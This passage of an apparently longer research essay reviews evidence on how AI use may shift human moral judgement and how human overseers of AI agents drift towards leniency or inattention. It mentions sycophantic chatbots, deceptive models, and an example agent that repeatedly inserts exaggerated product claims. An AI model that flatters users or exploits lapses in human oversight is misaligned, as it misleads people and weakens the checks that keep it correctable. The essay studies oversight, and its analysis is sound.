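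Users may not keep such a chatbot, however. In the *Science* experiments, people said they were about 13 percent more likely to return to an AI that took their side than to one that criticised them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 55 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to, and they didn't think its advice was more useful. An employer could require staff to use a stricter assistant for product pages, but people who ask for advice at home can switch to a more agreeable one.

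## Whether the effects grow with time and repetition

Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, but the employee at the air-purifier firm has worked with her agent for eight months. Repeated use could have a far larger effect than a single session, or very little effect, depending on how much of each day's influence lasts until the next and whether later days add as much as earlier ones.

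Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks people's honesty, empathy or moral judgement through weeks of ordinary AI use. The closest studies are experiments that retest people after a single session, such as Teng and colleagues' study and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, which both followed up after two weeks. Because participants discussed moral questions with a chatbot only once, these experiments show how an effect changes in the weeks after a conversation, but not whether further conversations would add to it.

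*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* compared people who had talked with a rule-based chatbot to people who had talked with a consequence-based one. Over two weeks, the gap between the groups in how strongly they favoured rules shrank by about 40 percent, and the gap in how strongly they favoured consequences shrank by about 25 percent.

These figures allow a rough calculation of what regular use might do. Suppose that a weekly conversation shifts someone's judgement by an amount a, and that a share r of any earlier shift survives each week. The total shift then levels off at

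a / (1 − r).

If the gaps in the experiment kept shrinking at the same rate, 77 to 86 percent of the effect would remain from one week to the next, so the combined effect of weekly conversations would level off at roughly four to seven times the effect of one. This assumes every conversation adds the same amount. The limit would be lower if later conversations added less, and higher if each one made the person more receptive to the next.

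Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call for research on how AI changes behaviour over repeated interactions and across whole populations. They also doubt that a human baseline unaffected by AI still exists. They are concerned with the data used to train future models, but a long-term study needs such a baseline too. People who avoid AI today probably differ from its users in other ways. For now, the evidence that effects accumulate comes mostly from experiments on repeated wrongdoing that didn't involve AI.

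### Lies that get larger

*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) discusses a 2016 experiment in which Neil Garrett and colleagues gave people many chances to lie. Participants saw pictures of jars holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much each jar contained. The partner supposedly believed that both of them earned the most when the advice was accurate, but in some rounds participants earned more if the partner overestimated.

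When participants could earn money by lying at their partner's expense, they overstated the amount by about £7 on average, and their lies grew over the 60 rounds. In a follow-up, lies that benefited only the partner did not grow. Tiredness or carelessness should have affected both kinds of lie, so repetition seems to make lies larger only when the liar gains from them.

The researchers also scanned the brains of 25 participants. Regions linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala, responded less and less to self-serving lies of the same size. The more this response dropped from one lie to the next, the larger the following lie tended to be. The scans can't show what people felt, and the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so fading discomfort is a natural explanation but not a proven one.

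If discomfort does fade with practice, it can fade only for someone who has started lying, so small lies could lead to larger ones. Suppose that full cheating on the die-roll task would earn a man 25 cents more but feel as bad as losing 30. He won't do it, and if he never lies, his discomfort won't fade. But adding one to each roll below six earns him 8 cents more and feels as bad as losing 5, so he does that. If each game reduces his discomfort with both kinds of lie by 5 percent, then after eight games full cheating feels as bad as losing about 20 cents. After subtracting the discomfort, full cheating is now worth about 5.1 cents to him and adding one is worth about 4.7, so he switches to full cheating.

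Some evidence suggests that dishonesty does not generally grow with repetition. In experiments where people repeatedly report coin tosses or die rolls, they do not clearly become more or less honest over time. Garrett's result may differ because the participants were unusual, or because practice makes it easier to lie to a partner but not on a form.

Reeck and Ariely examined whether some people eventually stop being honest altogether. In their pilot experiment, 36 students looked at 100 patterns of dots for one second each and said which side had more. They earned 0.5 cents for answering "left" and 5 cents for answering "right", even if the answer was wrong. They answered "right" for about 51 percent of the patterns that had more dots on the left, compared with 9 percent in an earlier round without pay.

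Nineteen of the 36 students eventually gave the better-paid answer every time. On average they began doing so around the 41st pattern, though one began at the third and another at the 89th. From then on they answered in about 0.4 seconds instead of 0.7. Reeck and Ariely conclude that these students were no longer deciding each time whether to lie. But they compared the constant cheating with answers from earlier in the session, so practice or boredom could also have made the students faster.

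Research on dishonesty calls for more caution than most, because statistical checks suggest that many of its published findings would not replicate. Dan Ariely co-wrote both of these papers, as well as a well-known paper on honesty that a journal retracted in 2021 because it relied on fabricated data from an insurance company. Ariely has denied fabricating the data. The retraction doesn't discredit his other work, and Garrett collected the data for the 2016 experiment and analysed them with Tali Sharot. The data from the first three experiments by Reeck and Ariely are public, so others can check them. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on either paper until an independent team has repeated the experiments.

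### A slope or a cliff

How a temptation grows may matter more than how often it occurs. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies that tested this over several rounds. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. The researchers used hidden codes on the worksheets to identify who had taken too much. The students were split into three groups that differed only in the pay for each correct answer.

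| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pay | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Sudden rise | nothing | nothing | $2.50 |
| Gradual rise | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |

In the maths experiment, students whose pay rose gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others, though this is a rough estimate because each group had about 24 students. The group with constant pay had just as many chances to cheat and more to gain from the early ones, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. Welsh and colleagues think that people easily excuse taking an extra 25 cents, then reuse the excuse when the stakes are higher. In one study, they measured such excuses just before the last round. People who had faced a gradual rise made more excuses and went on to cheat more.

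Bribery seems to work the other way. In four experiments, Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do it at once than when they had to start with a minor act. In the game, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, some players could invite a public official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later bidding rounds, and then take the official on holiday to extend the advantage to every round. Others could buy the full advantage in one step for the same total cost, and many more of them did.

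The results may differ because a banquet for an official already looks like bribery. Players who took the gradual route therefore had to do something plainly wrong twice, while those who took the direct route had to do it once. The students, by contrast, started with an offence so small that it hardly seemed wrong.

Both patterns could apply to the employee. Asking for "stronger copy" is easy to excuse, so her requests might start there and gradually become more dishonest. But if the agent offered her an invented customer quotation, she might accept it without months of smaller lies beforehand. Someone who looked only for a gradual decline would miss this.

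### Meeting the same wrongdoing again

The employee also sees wrongdoing she did not ask for, such as the "up to 99 percent" that the agent puts on page after page. People judge an act less harshly when they have come across it before. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, showed this in seven experiments with 3,301 people, who rated wrongdoings as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read descriptions of them. The descriptions upset people less the second time. The effect disappeared when Effron told people to base their judgements on reason rather than emotion.

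Those participants gave their ratings minutes after first reading the descriptions. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* describes a longer experiment, carried out during participants' daily lives. For 15 days, Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent 607 Americans five text messages a day with news headlines, some of them about invented corporate misdeeds, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Each headline appeared between one and 15 times. On day 16, participants rated how unethical eight of these misdeeds and eight new ones were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

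The familiar misdeeds scored 79.4 on average and the new ones 80.9. This 1.5-point difference is about half the size of the effect in comparable laboratory experiments, but it persisted despite distractions and a gap of at least a day. People also felt less angry about the familiar misdeeds, which statistically accounted for about two thirds of the difference.

Each further encounter mattered less than the one before. By the researchers' estimate, someone who has seen a headline n times, counting the final rating, judges the misdeed less harshly than at first sight by about

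0.80 × ln(n) points,

where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 0.6 points after two viewings and 2.2 after sixteen. If the same curve continued, a fall of ten points would take more than a quarter of a million viewings. Nobody should trust the curve that far, but it suggests that repetition of this kind takes the edge off disapproval without turning it into approval.

The finding has held up in later experiments from the same laboratory. The online supplement to Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, reports two, with 1,003 and 807 people, in which ratings of familiar misdeeds were 1.9 and 3.1 points lower. But when Brady and Effron showed participants over a million angry reactions to each repeated misdeed, people still felt less about it but no longer condemned it less. Apparently they took the outrage as a sign that the act was notorious.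 The employee sees no such outrage when an exaggeration appears on her own screen.

These experiments are evidence that people get used to a particular misdeed. They can't show whether people's general standards fall, because they compared familiar misdeeds with new ones that the same people rated at the same time. If two weeks of bad news had made participants more lenient about everything, both ratings would have dropped and the difference between them would have stayed the same. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to carry over to different descriptions of the same act, but they haven't tested this. The experiments also leave open whether forty exaggerated pages would make the employee more tolerant of a different misdeed, such as an invented testimonial.

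She may also start to believe the claim. Participants rated false headlines they had seen before as more likely to be true than new ones (51 versus 47 out of 100). If something similar happens with "up to 99 percent", she will believe the line more each time she publishes it, even though it is no more accurate than at the start.

### Repeated dealings with AI

In 2020, Johnathan Mell and colleagues reported experimental evidence of more deception among people who had experience negotiating with software agents. However, negotiators partly accept bluffing as normal, so people may have learned how to bargain rather than become more tolerant of lying.

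In 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that people became more biased over successive rounds with a biased AI. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. An AI trained on slightly biased human answers exaggerated the bias, and new participants who worked with it gradually adopted some of that larger bias. If such an AI were then trained on the new participants' answers, the bias could grow further.

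A similar loop could affect moral judgement. If the employee approves slightly exaggerated pages and her firm trains its agent on them, the agent could then exaggerate a little more. But people have little reason to resist a suggestion about whether a face looks sad, and they may hold more firmly to a belief about fraud. The experiment therefore makes the loop plausible but does not show that it would shift moral judgements as far as it shifted judgements of faces.

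### What could cancel the growth

Some effects may shrink as people get used to AI. A participant who meets an experimental bot for the first time may insult or exploit it just to see what happens. An employee who has used a bot for eight months no longer has that curiosity, so an experiment that covers only the first ten minutes of use could overstate how badly she behaves.

People also make up for past misconduct. Someone who lied in the morning may be especially scrupulous in the afternoon to restore her good opinion of herself. People also treat a good deed as permission for a bad one. Reeck and Ariely point out that research on both effects has mostly covered only two acts in a row, so their combined effect over months is unclear. If lapses and repairs alternate, a person's average conduct could stay level for years, while her result on any single test would depend on when she took it.

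Finally, people may learn to treat machines and people differently. An employee who swears at her agent every day and then writes politely to a colleague is practising that distinction as much as the swearing. Pillai and colleagues mention research in which dulled reactions recovered with time, especially in a new setting, such as home instead of work. Harrell and Traeger's cooperation game gives mixed support. The goodwill players gained from a cooperative partner disappeared within a few rounds with someone new, but the damage from a partner who always defected lasted until the end.

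No one has measured how strong any of these processes is in long-term AI use, so it is impossible to tell whether they outweigh the habituation. Even a study that tested the same people for months would miss a decline in a population's moral standards that came from changes in who belongs to it rather than changes in individuals.

### A population that gets worse while its members stay the same

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, by Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu, describes how this could happen. The cause in their model is an AI that cannot misbehave.

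The model begins with a large population of two types of people, selfish people and conditional cooperators. They meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the usual payoffs: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. Conditional cooperators get extra satisfaction, worth 3, when both sides cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by defecting against a cooperative partner.

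A conditional cooperator can't see which type she is facing. If the other person cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 6p to her on average, and defecting is worth

5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 6p ≥ 4p + 1, that is, when p is at least one half. If only 40 percent of the population are conditional cooperators, the chance of meeting a cooperator is too low even if all of them cooperate, so they all defect to protect themselves. Everyone then earns 1, and an observer could not tell the two types apart.

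Next, each player chooses one of two kinds of AI agent to play for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can also choose not to. Both are amoral in the sense used here. Before the game begins, each player sees which kind the other chose.

Selfish people never choose the moral AI, because it would stop them from defecting. For a conditional cooperator, it solves the problem of trust. Another conditional cooperator who sees it knows that she will cooperate, and so cooperates too. Suppose nobody else has adopted it yet, and let x be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. With probability x, she meets one of them and gets 6 instead of 1, a gain of 5. With probability 1 − x, she meets a selfish person and gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. Adopting the moral AI pays if

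5x > 1 − x,

or x > 1/6. Cooperation therefore becomes possible when only a sixth of people are inclined to it, compared with half before.

Not all conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, because once many have, the others can cooperate with them and still be free to defect against everyone else. At a share of 40 percent, the model settles with 70 percent of conditional cooperators using the moral AI.

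But selfish people can also see the moral AI and know that its users can't retaliate, so they take the 5 and leave the user with nothing. The table shows average earnings in points, calculated from the model's formulas and excluding the extra satisfaction.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's average earnings |
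|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 40 percent, both types earn more than the 1 point they would get without the moral AI, but selfish people gain far more. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings slowly becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and fewer of those who remain find the moral AI worthwhile. The share stops falling at one sixth, where nobody uses the moral AI and everyone defects again.

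Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40 percent, because both types earned the same. The AI produced cooperation for a while but left fewer people who wanted to cooperate, even though no one in the model became less moral.

Ao and Wu tested how much the result depends on their assumptions. If players can see each other's AI only half the time, the moral AI is less useful and people abandon it sooner, so the decline stops at a third instead of a sixth. If the moral AI fails to enforce cooperation 10 percent of the time, the decline goes slightly further, to about 15.5 percent, because the occasional chance to defect makes the AI more attractive to conditional cooperators, who then keep using it longer while selfish people exploit them.

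Letting people refuse to play makes the biggest difference. Everyone might then choose the moral AI and turn away anyone without it. Selfish people would choose it too, because otherwise no one would trade with them. Both types would then earn 3, and the decline would stop. The model doesn't guarantee this outcome, since other stable patterns still favour selfish people.

The model leaves out the option to refuse a deal, which real markets usually allow, as well as reputations and repeat customers. Its payoffs are illustrative, and no data show that preferences spread in proportion to earnings. That assumption is most believable for firms. If companies whose agents never exaggerate lose sales to companies whose agents do, the honest companies may shrink or close, and the average seller then becomes less honest without any seller changing their mind.

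Researchers who surveyed a new sample of sellers in such a market every few years would find falling standards, and might blame AI for corrupting people. Following the same sellers for as long as they stayed in business would show no change. To understand what had happened, researchers would need both kinds of data and a record of who had left the market.

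## How an overseer's judgement can become more lenient

Overseers check an AI system's actions and stop the unacceptable ones, so a change in their judgement alone can do harm. The employee at the air-purifier firm is a small-scale overseer, because she decides whether each page her agent writes goes online. If she becomes more lenient, buyers will read more false claims, even if she never asks the agent for one. This differs from Ao and Wu's model, in which a population becomes less honest although nobody's judgement changes.

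The overseer's task is to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Letting an unacceptable action through is a miss, and stopping an acceptable one is a false alarm. If she starts to miss more, she may have become more lenient, or she may have become worse at telling the two kinds of action apart. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence.

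### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose we put a number on how bad each action looks to the overseer. Acceptable actions average 0 and unacceptable ones average 2. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some acceptable actions look worse to her than some unacceptable ones. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, which measures how well she tells the two kinds apart. Her threshold is how bad an action must look before she flags it.

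| Overseer | Sensitivity | Threshold | Unacceptable actions caught | Acceptable actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| More lenient | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Less discerning | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 16% |

Either change raises her misses from 16 to 31 percent, so a manager who counts only misses can't tell which has happened. False alarms fall only if her threshold has risen. The manager may welcome that fall, because fewer colleagues will complain that she held back a good page.

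With both rates, the manager can work backwards. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, then

sensitivity = z(share caught) − z(share wrongly flagged).

For the more lenient overseer this gives 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, and for the less discerning one 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5.

The employee can raise her threshold for flagging without lowering her moral standards. She may still think a claim is dishonest but let it pass because her manager dislikes delays. A higher threshold may also be appropriate if she was too strict at the start. The job calls for good calibration, meaning a threshold close to the one the role requires.

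### The argument for drift

Overseers may become more lenient because they see many violations. Repetition may make violations look milder, which would raise overseers' threshold for objecting.

How often overseers see violations depends on the AI system, since rates of deception varied widely between models in recent tests. Overseers would see violations every day from the worst agent but might go months without seeing one from the best.

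The claim that repeated violations look milder has good experimental support, although the moral repetition effect was small in daily life.

However, the conclusion about the threshold doesn't follow. Suppose familiar violations come to look milder, and their average falls from 2 to 1.5, while acceptable actions look the same. With her threshold still at 1, the overseer catches 69 percent of the familiar violations and wrongly flags 16 percent of acceptable actions, just like the less discerning overseer in the table. She has become lenient about one kind of violation but would still catch an unfamiliar kind as often as before. A steady rate of false alarms therefore can't rule out this narrower leniency. To detect it, a manager would have to compare how often she catches familiar and unfamiliar violations.

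Seeing many violations could also make an overseer lenient by making other cases look mild in comparison. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became more common, people stopped calling some borderline dots blue that they had called blue earlier. An overseer whose agent starts to misbehave more often might likewise begin to accept borderline actions, though the researchers tested the effect of such an increase only with dots.

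Evidence from courts suggests that comparison affects moral judgements too. Leibovitch (2017), in *Punishing on a Curve*, argues that judges measure each defendant against the others they see, so they punish a given offence more leniently if their other cases are graver. The main evidence comes from Leibovitch's earlier study, *Relative judgments* (2016), which used Pennsylvania sentencing data to compare similar judges whose caseloads happened to differ in gravity. Judges with milder caseloads gave longer sentences and more often exceeded the sentencing guidelines' recommended range.

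*Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023), another study of judges, found the opposite in 117,915 sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois. In the ten days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, judges gave other defendants sentences 97 days longer (13 percent of the average) than judges in the same courthouse who had not just sentenced a murderer. Srinivasan thinks the long murder sentence may serve as an anchor, a reference number that shifts later judgements towards it, but can't exclude other explanations.

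The two results can both be true, because one concerns a judge's general caseload and the other concerns the days after a single grave case. An overseer who only flags or passes actions has no sentence length to use as an anchor, so Leibovitch's finding is probably the better guide to the overseer's job. But sentencing decides how much to punish someone already found guilty, and neither study shows that judges change their minds about what counts as a crime.

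### When violations become rare

If an AI system improves, its overseer will see fewer violations, and Levari and colleagues found that people became stricter as violations became rarer. They asked 84 Harvard students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. Online raters had already judged how ethical the proposals were. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching.

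For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout the study. For the others, the share fell in steps after the 96th proposal, from 33 percent to about 4 percent. By the end, these students were rejecting ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, which in signal detection theory means that their threshold for rejecting a proposal had fallen. The first group's decisions on ambiguous proposals had not changed.

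In the experiments with dots, the effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rare, and even when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. It is less clear whether the effect is as strong for moral judgements. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found the same widening when clear symptoms became rare, but the effects were small. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on a site where researchers propose replications, lists the original paper as a candidate that still needs collaborators.

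Research on visual search suggests the opposite. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people who search images for a target miss it more often when it is rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare can raise the share people miss from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This shift was very large, at 1.80 standard deviations, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower, but there is little doubt about the direction.

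People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An overseer might therefore be good at catching everyday exaggerations but still miss the one page containing an invented safety certificate.

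Some of these misses happen because people answer too quickly, not because of their threshold. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people often do this when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer targets if they can correct their last answer.

But a higher threshold is also what one would expect from someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible. If a share p of actions is unacceptable and sensitivity is 2, the threshold that minimises the total number of mistakes is

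1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / p).

This equals 1 when half of the actions are unacceptable and rises to about 2.1 when a tenth are. The table shows the effect of this increase on 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unacceptable.

| Threshold | Violations missed | Acceptable actions wrongly flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 143 | 159 |
| 2.1 | 54 | 16 | 70 |

The overseer's leniency cuts her total mistakes by more than half, but she lets through over three times as many violations. This trade-off makes sense only if a missed violation is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best threshold is still 1. An employer who rewards overseers for overall accuracy therefore encourages them to be lenient whenever violations are rare.

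### What feedback changes

The students on the mock ethics board became stricter as violations became rare, while people searching images became more reluctant to report a target when targets became rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) attributed much of this difference to whether people are told if their answers are right. People in search experiments often get this feedback, but the students on the board never did.

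Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot experiment and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent. Each of the 51 people in the analysis did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. After the cut, they called more borderline dots blue when they had no feedback, but fewer when they had it.

The researchers think that people try to keep behaving as they did before, and that feedback changes the information they rely on to do so. Someone without feedback notices only that she is saying "blue" less often, suspects that she has become too strict about the word, and applies it more loosely. Someone with feedback sees her mistakes. Since most dots are now purple, most of her mistakes are purple dots that she called blue, so she becomes more reluctant to say "blue".

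Later studies confirmed the effect of feedback more clearly than the effect of having no feedback. The table shows how readily people identified a borderline case as a target once targets had become rare. The results for skin lesions come from *How one block of trials influences the next*, and those for blood cells come from Caruso and colleagues' summary of *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. Lyu and colleagues report the other results, except those for the ethics board.

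| Target | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | Less readily | More readily |
| Rounded shapes | Less readily | More readily, unless people had just done the task with feedback |
| Skin lesions | Less readily | Slightly more readily, perhaps by chance |
| Matching fingerprints | Less readily | No change |
| Cancerous blood cells | Less readily | No clear change |
| Unethical research proposals | Not tested | More readily |

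None of these studies tested feedback on moral judgements, which would be harder to give. An experimenter can decide which dots are blue, but a participant might disagree with someone's ruling on whether the itching experiment is ethical.

A working overseer probably hears about her false alarms but hardly any of her misses. If the employee wrongly holds back a page, a colleague may complain the same day, but if she passes a false claim, she may never find out, because few buyers test their air purifiers. This imbalance should push her towards leniency. That is only a guess, since Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of intermittent feedback are unknown.

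### Moderators and annotators

Content moderators, who decide which posts to remove from online platforms, are perhaps the closest existing equivalent to overseers of AI. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 of them, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, and later in the session judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5 percent of the familiar headlines as true, compared with 45.3 percent of the new ones, and the gap was about as large for false headlines as for true ones.

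Moderators evidently tended to believe familiar claims despite their professional experience. An overseer with the same tendency might approve more false claims without becoming more tolerant of lies.

A heavy workload could also make an overseer appear more lenient. The University of Queensland (2025) describes interviews with moderators in India who routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or roughly one every 19 seconds. They commonly chose whichever decision took the least time. If approving a post is quicker than removing it, a busier moderator will approve more, and her judgement may recover as soon as she has fewer posts to check.

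Annotators, who label text for research or AI training, leave a record of their decisions over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. But they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on, so speed alone was a poor sign of declining quality.

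*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used a better test of drift. Two annotators marked examples of a style of academic writing as annoying or not, and the researchers secretly showed each of them 80 items twice. One annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of these items, and the other to 67. For both, few labels changed to or from "annoying". The second annotator marked 5.6 percent of the recent papers as annoying in one batch and 10 percent in a later batch, labelled on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. At least in this tiny sample, judgement varied between days but did not drift steadily, and the one visible change was towards strictness.

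Such records are scarce for moral judgements. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) tests software that decides when to leave a case to a human expert whose accuracy changes over time. It cites research in which judgements of abusive language shifted between labelling sessions. But its own dataset of 24,783 tweets, labelled for hate speech, did not record each annotator's accuracy over time, so the researchers simulated an expert who gets worse. None of these studies followed people who review the actions of AI agents, and the ethics board in the Harvard experiment consisted of students whose decisions affected nobody.

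### Reference cases, written criteria and second ratings

An employer can check for drift by mixing cases with known answers into an overseer's normal work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a hospital study that did this over nine months with 50 scans showing cancer and 50 without. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Without the inserted scans, many such misses would have been discovered only later, if at all.

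Reference cases for an overseer should include plenty of acceptable actions, because false alarms distinguish a higher threshold from lower sensitivity. Suppose the employee's threshold rises from 1 to 1.5 over six months. If she judges 50 acceptable pages at the start and again at the end, she will wrongly flag about 8 the first time and about 3 the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 pages each time, she will wrongly flag about 32 and then about 13, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

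Reusing the pages would make the comparison more exact, but she might remember her earlier answers. Seeing the violations again could also make them look milder, and the test would then create some of the leniency it was meant to detect. New pages that other people have rated as equally bad would avoid both problems.

Reference cases can also correct a threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. This also increased false alarms, as expected if it lowered the threshold without improving sensitivity. An overseer could start the day with a similar burst of known violations, though it might help only with the kinds of violation it contains.

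Constant feedback is less promising. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals check for fake IDs, found that feedback contributed to misses when fakes were rare. Constant feedback is also impractical, because an employer who already knew the right answer to every case wouldn't need an overseer.

Written criteria should help most where they leave little to judgement. Telling people to be consistent failed in the dot experiments, but those people had no definition of blue to apply. A rule that every percentage must match the firm's own test would settle the 99 percent claim regardless of what else the employee had read that week. Sentencing guidelines leave more to judgement because they give a range and allow exceptions, and the judges in Leibovitch's research still differed according to their caseloads. Leibovitch proposes also showing judges how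 other courts have sentenced the same offence. An overseer could similarly see how colleagues elsewhere had ruled on comparable actions, but this remains a proposal.

When an overseer applies a criterion may also matter. In a further experiment with 239 moderators, Lin and colleagues asked some to judge whether headlines were accurate, rather than interesting, the first time they saw them. For them, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable. Asking an overseer "Is this true?" about each new claim would take little effort, but the experiment tested this only within one session and only for factual accuracy.

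Evidence on whether a second rater helps is mixed. When Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together, it did not help. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory study of mammograms by Melina Kunar and colleagues in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers. It also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person searched for a different kind of target. Overseers could divide their work in the same way, with one checking an agent's pages for false claims and another checking whether it had used customers' private data.

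In theory, a second rating can make up for much of the leniency. Suppose two overseers have drifted to a threshold of 1.5, so each catches 69 percent of violations and wrongly flags 7 percent of acceptable actions. If they judge separately and either can stop an action, together they miss 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10 percent, of violations and wrongly flag about 13 percent of acceptable actions. Both error rates are lower than those of one overseer with the original threshold of 1.

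The calculation assumes that the two raters' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if the same well-written falsehood fools both. Their agreement is also poor evidence that neither has become more lenient, because two people who have spent a year reading the same agent's exaggerations may both have done so. At least one rater should therefore come from a different job or have a different caseload.

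## How an overseer can stop paying attention

An overseer with strict standards will still miss a violation she doesn't look at. The employee at the air-purifier firm would still call the 99 percent figure a lie, but she no longer checks it, so correcting her judgement would achieve little.

Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, suggests several reasons why an overseer might stop paying attention. People's attention fades during a long watch, and they check a system less when it is usually right. They may also feel less responsible for a decision a machine has made.

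### Attention during a long watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying lapses of attention in 1943, when radar operators were missing submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, about one a second. They had to press a key whenever it made one of its occasional double steps. After the first half hour, they missed more of them.

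*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls this decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, according to the review *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), so it doesn't need a moral explanation.

Researchers disagree about what gets worse. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and concluded that people become less able to tell targets from non-targets, with an average loss of sensitivity of 0.71 relative to the random variation in scores. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many of the newer tasks are so easy that people hardly ever give a false alarm. If people then become more reluctant to report a target, they miss more targets but their false alarms can't fall any further, and the standard formula wrongly shows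 a loss of sensitivity.

People may also stop paying attention for a while. Suppose an overseer has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1, so she catches 84 percent of violations and wrongly flags 16 percent of acceptable actions. If she starts letting one action in five through unread, she will catch 67 percent and wrongly flag 13 percent. Her manager would calculate a sensitivity of about 1.6 and a threshold of about 1.1 from these rates, and would conclude that she had become less discerning and slightly more lenient, although she judges the actions she reads as she did before.

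Glaring violations can help show whether an overseer's threshold has risen or she has stopped reading every action. If they look twice as bad to her as ordinary ones (an average of 4 instead of 2), she will catch over 99 percent of them as long as she reads everything, even if her threshold has risen to 1.5. If she skips one action in five, she will catch only 80 percent. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of a large vigilance study in which a related method was used to separate lapses from sensitivity. The apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, and there was evidence of lapses instead.

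These experiments are most relevant to someone who watches an agent work in real time, when a bad action may be over in a second. The employee can choose when to read her pages, so she can take a break without missing anything. Her inattention probably comes more from expecting the pages to be fine.

### Why people check a reliable system less

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that it is a matter of attention. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), they found that people look less at whatever a machine is handling for them.

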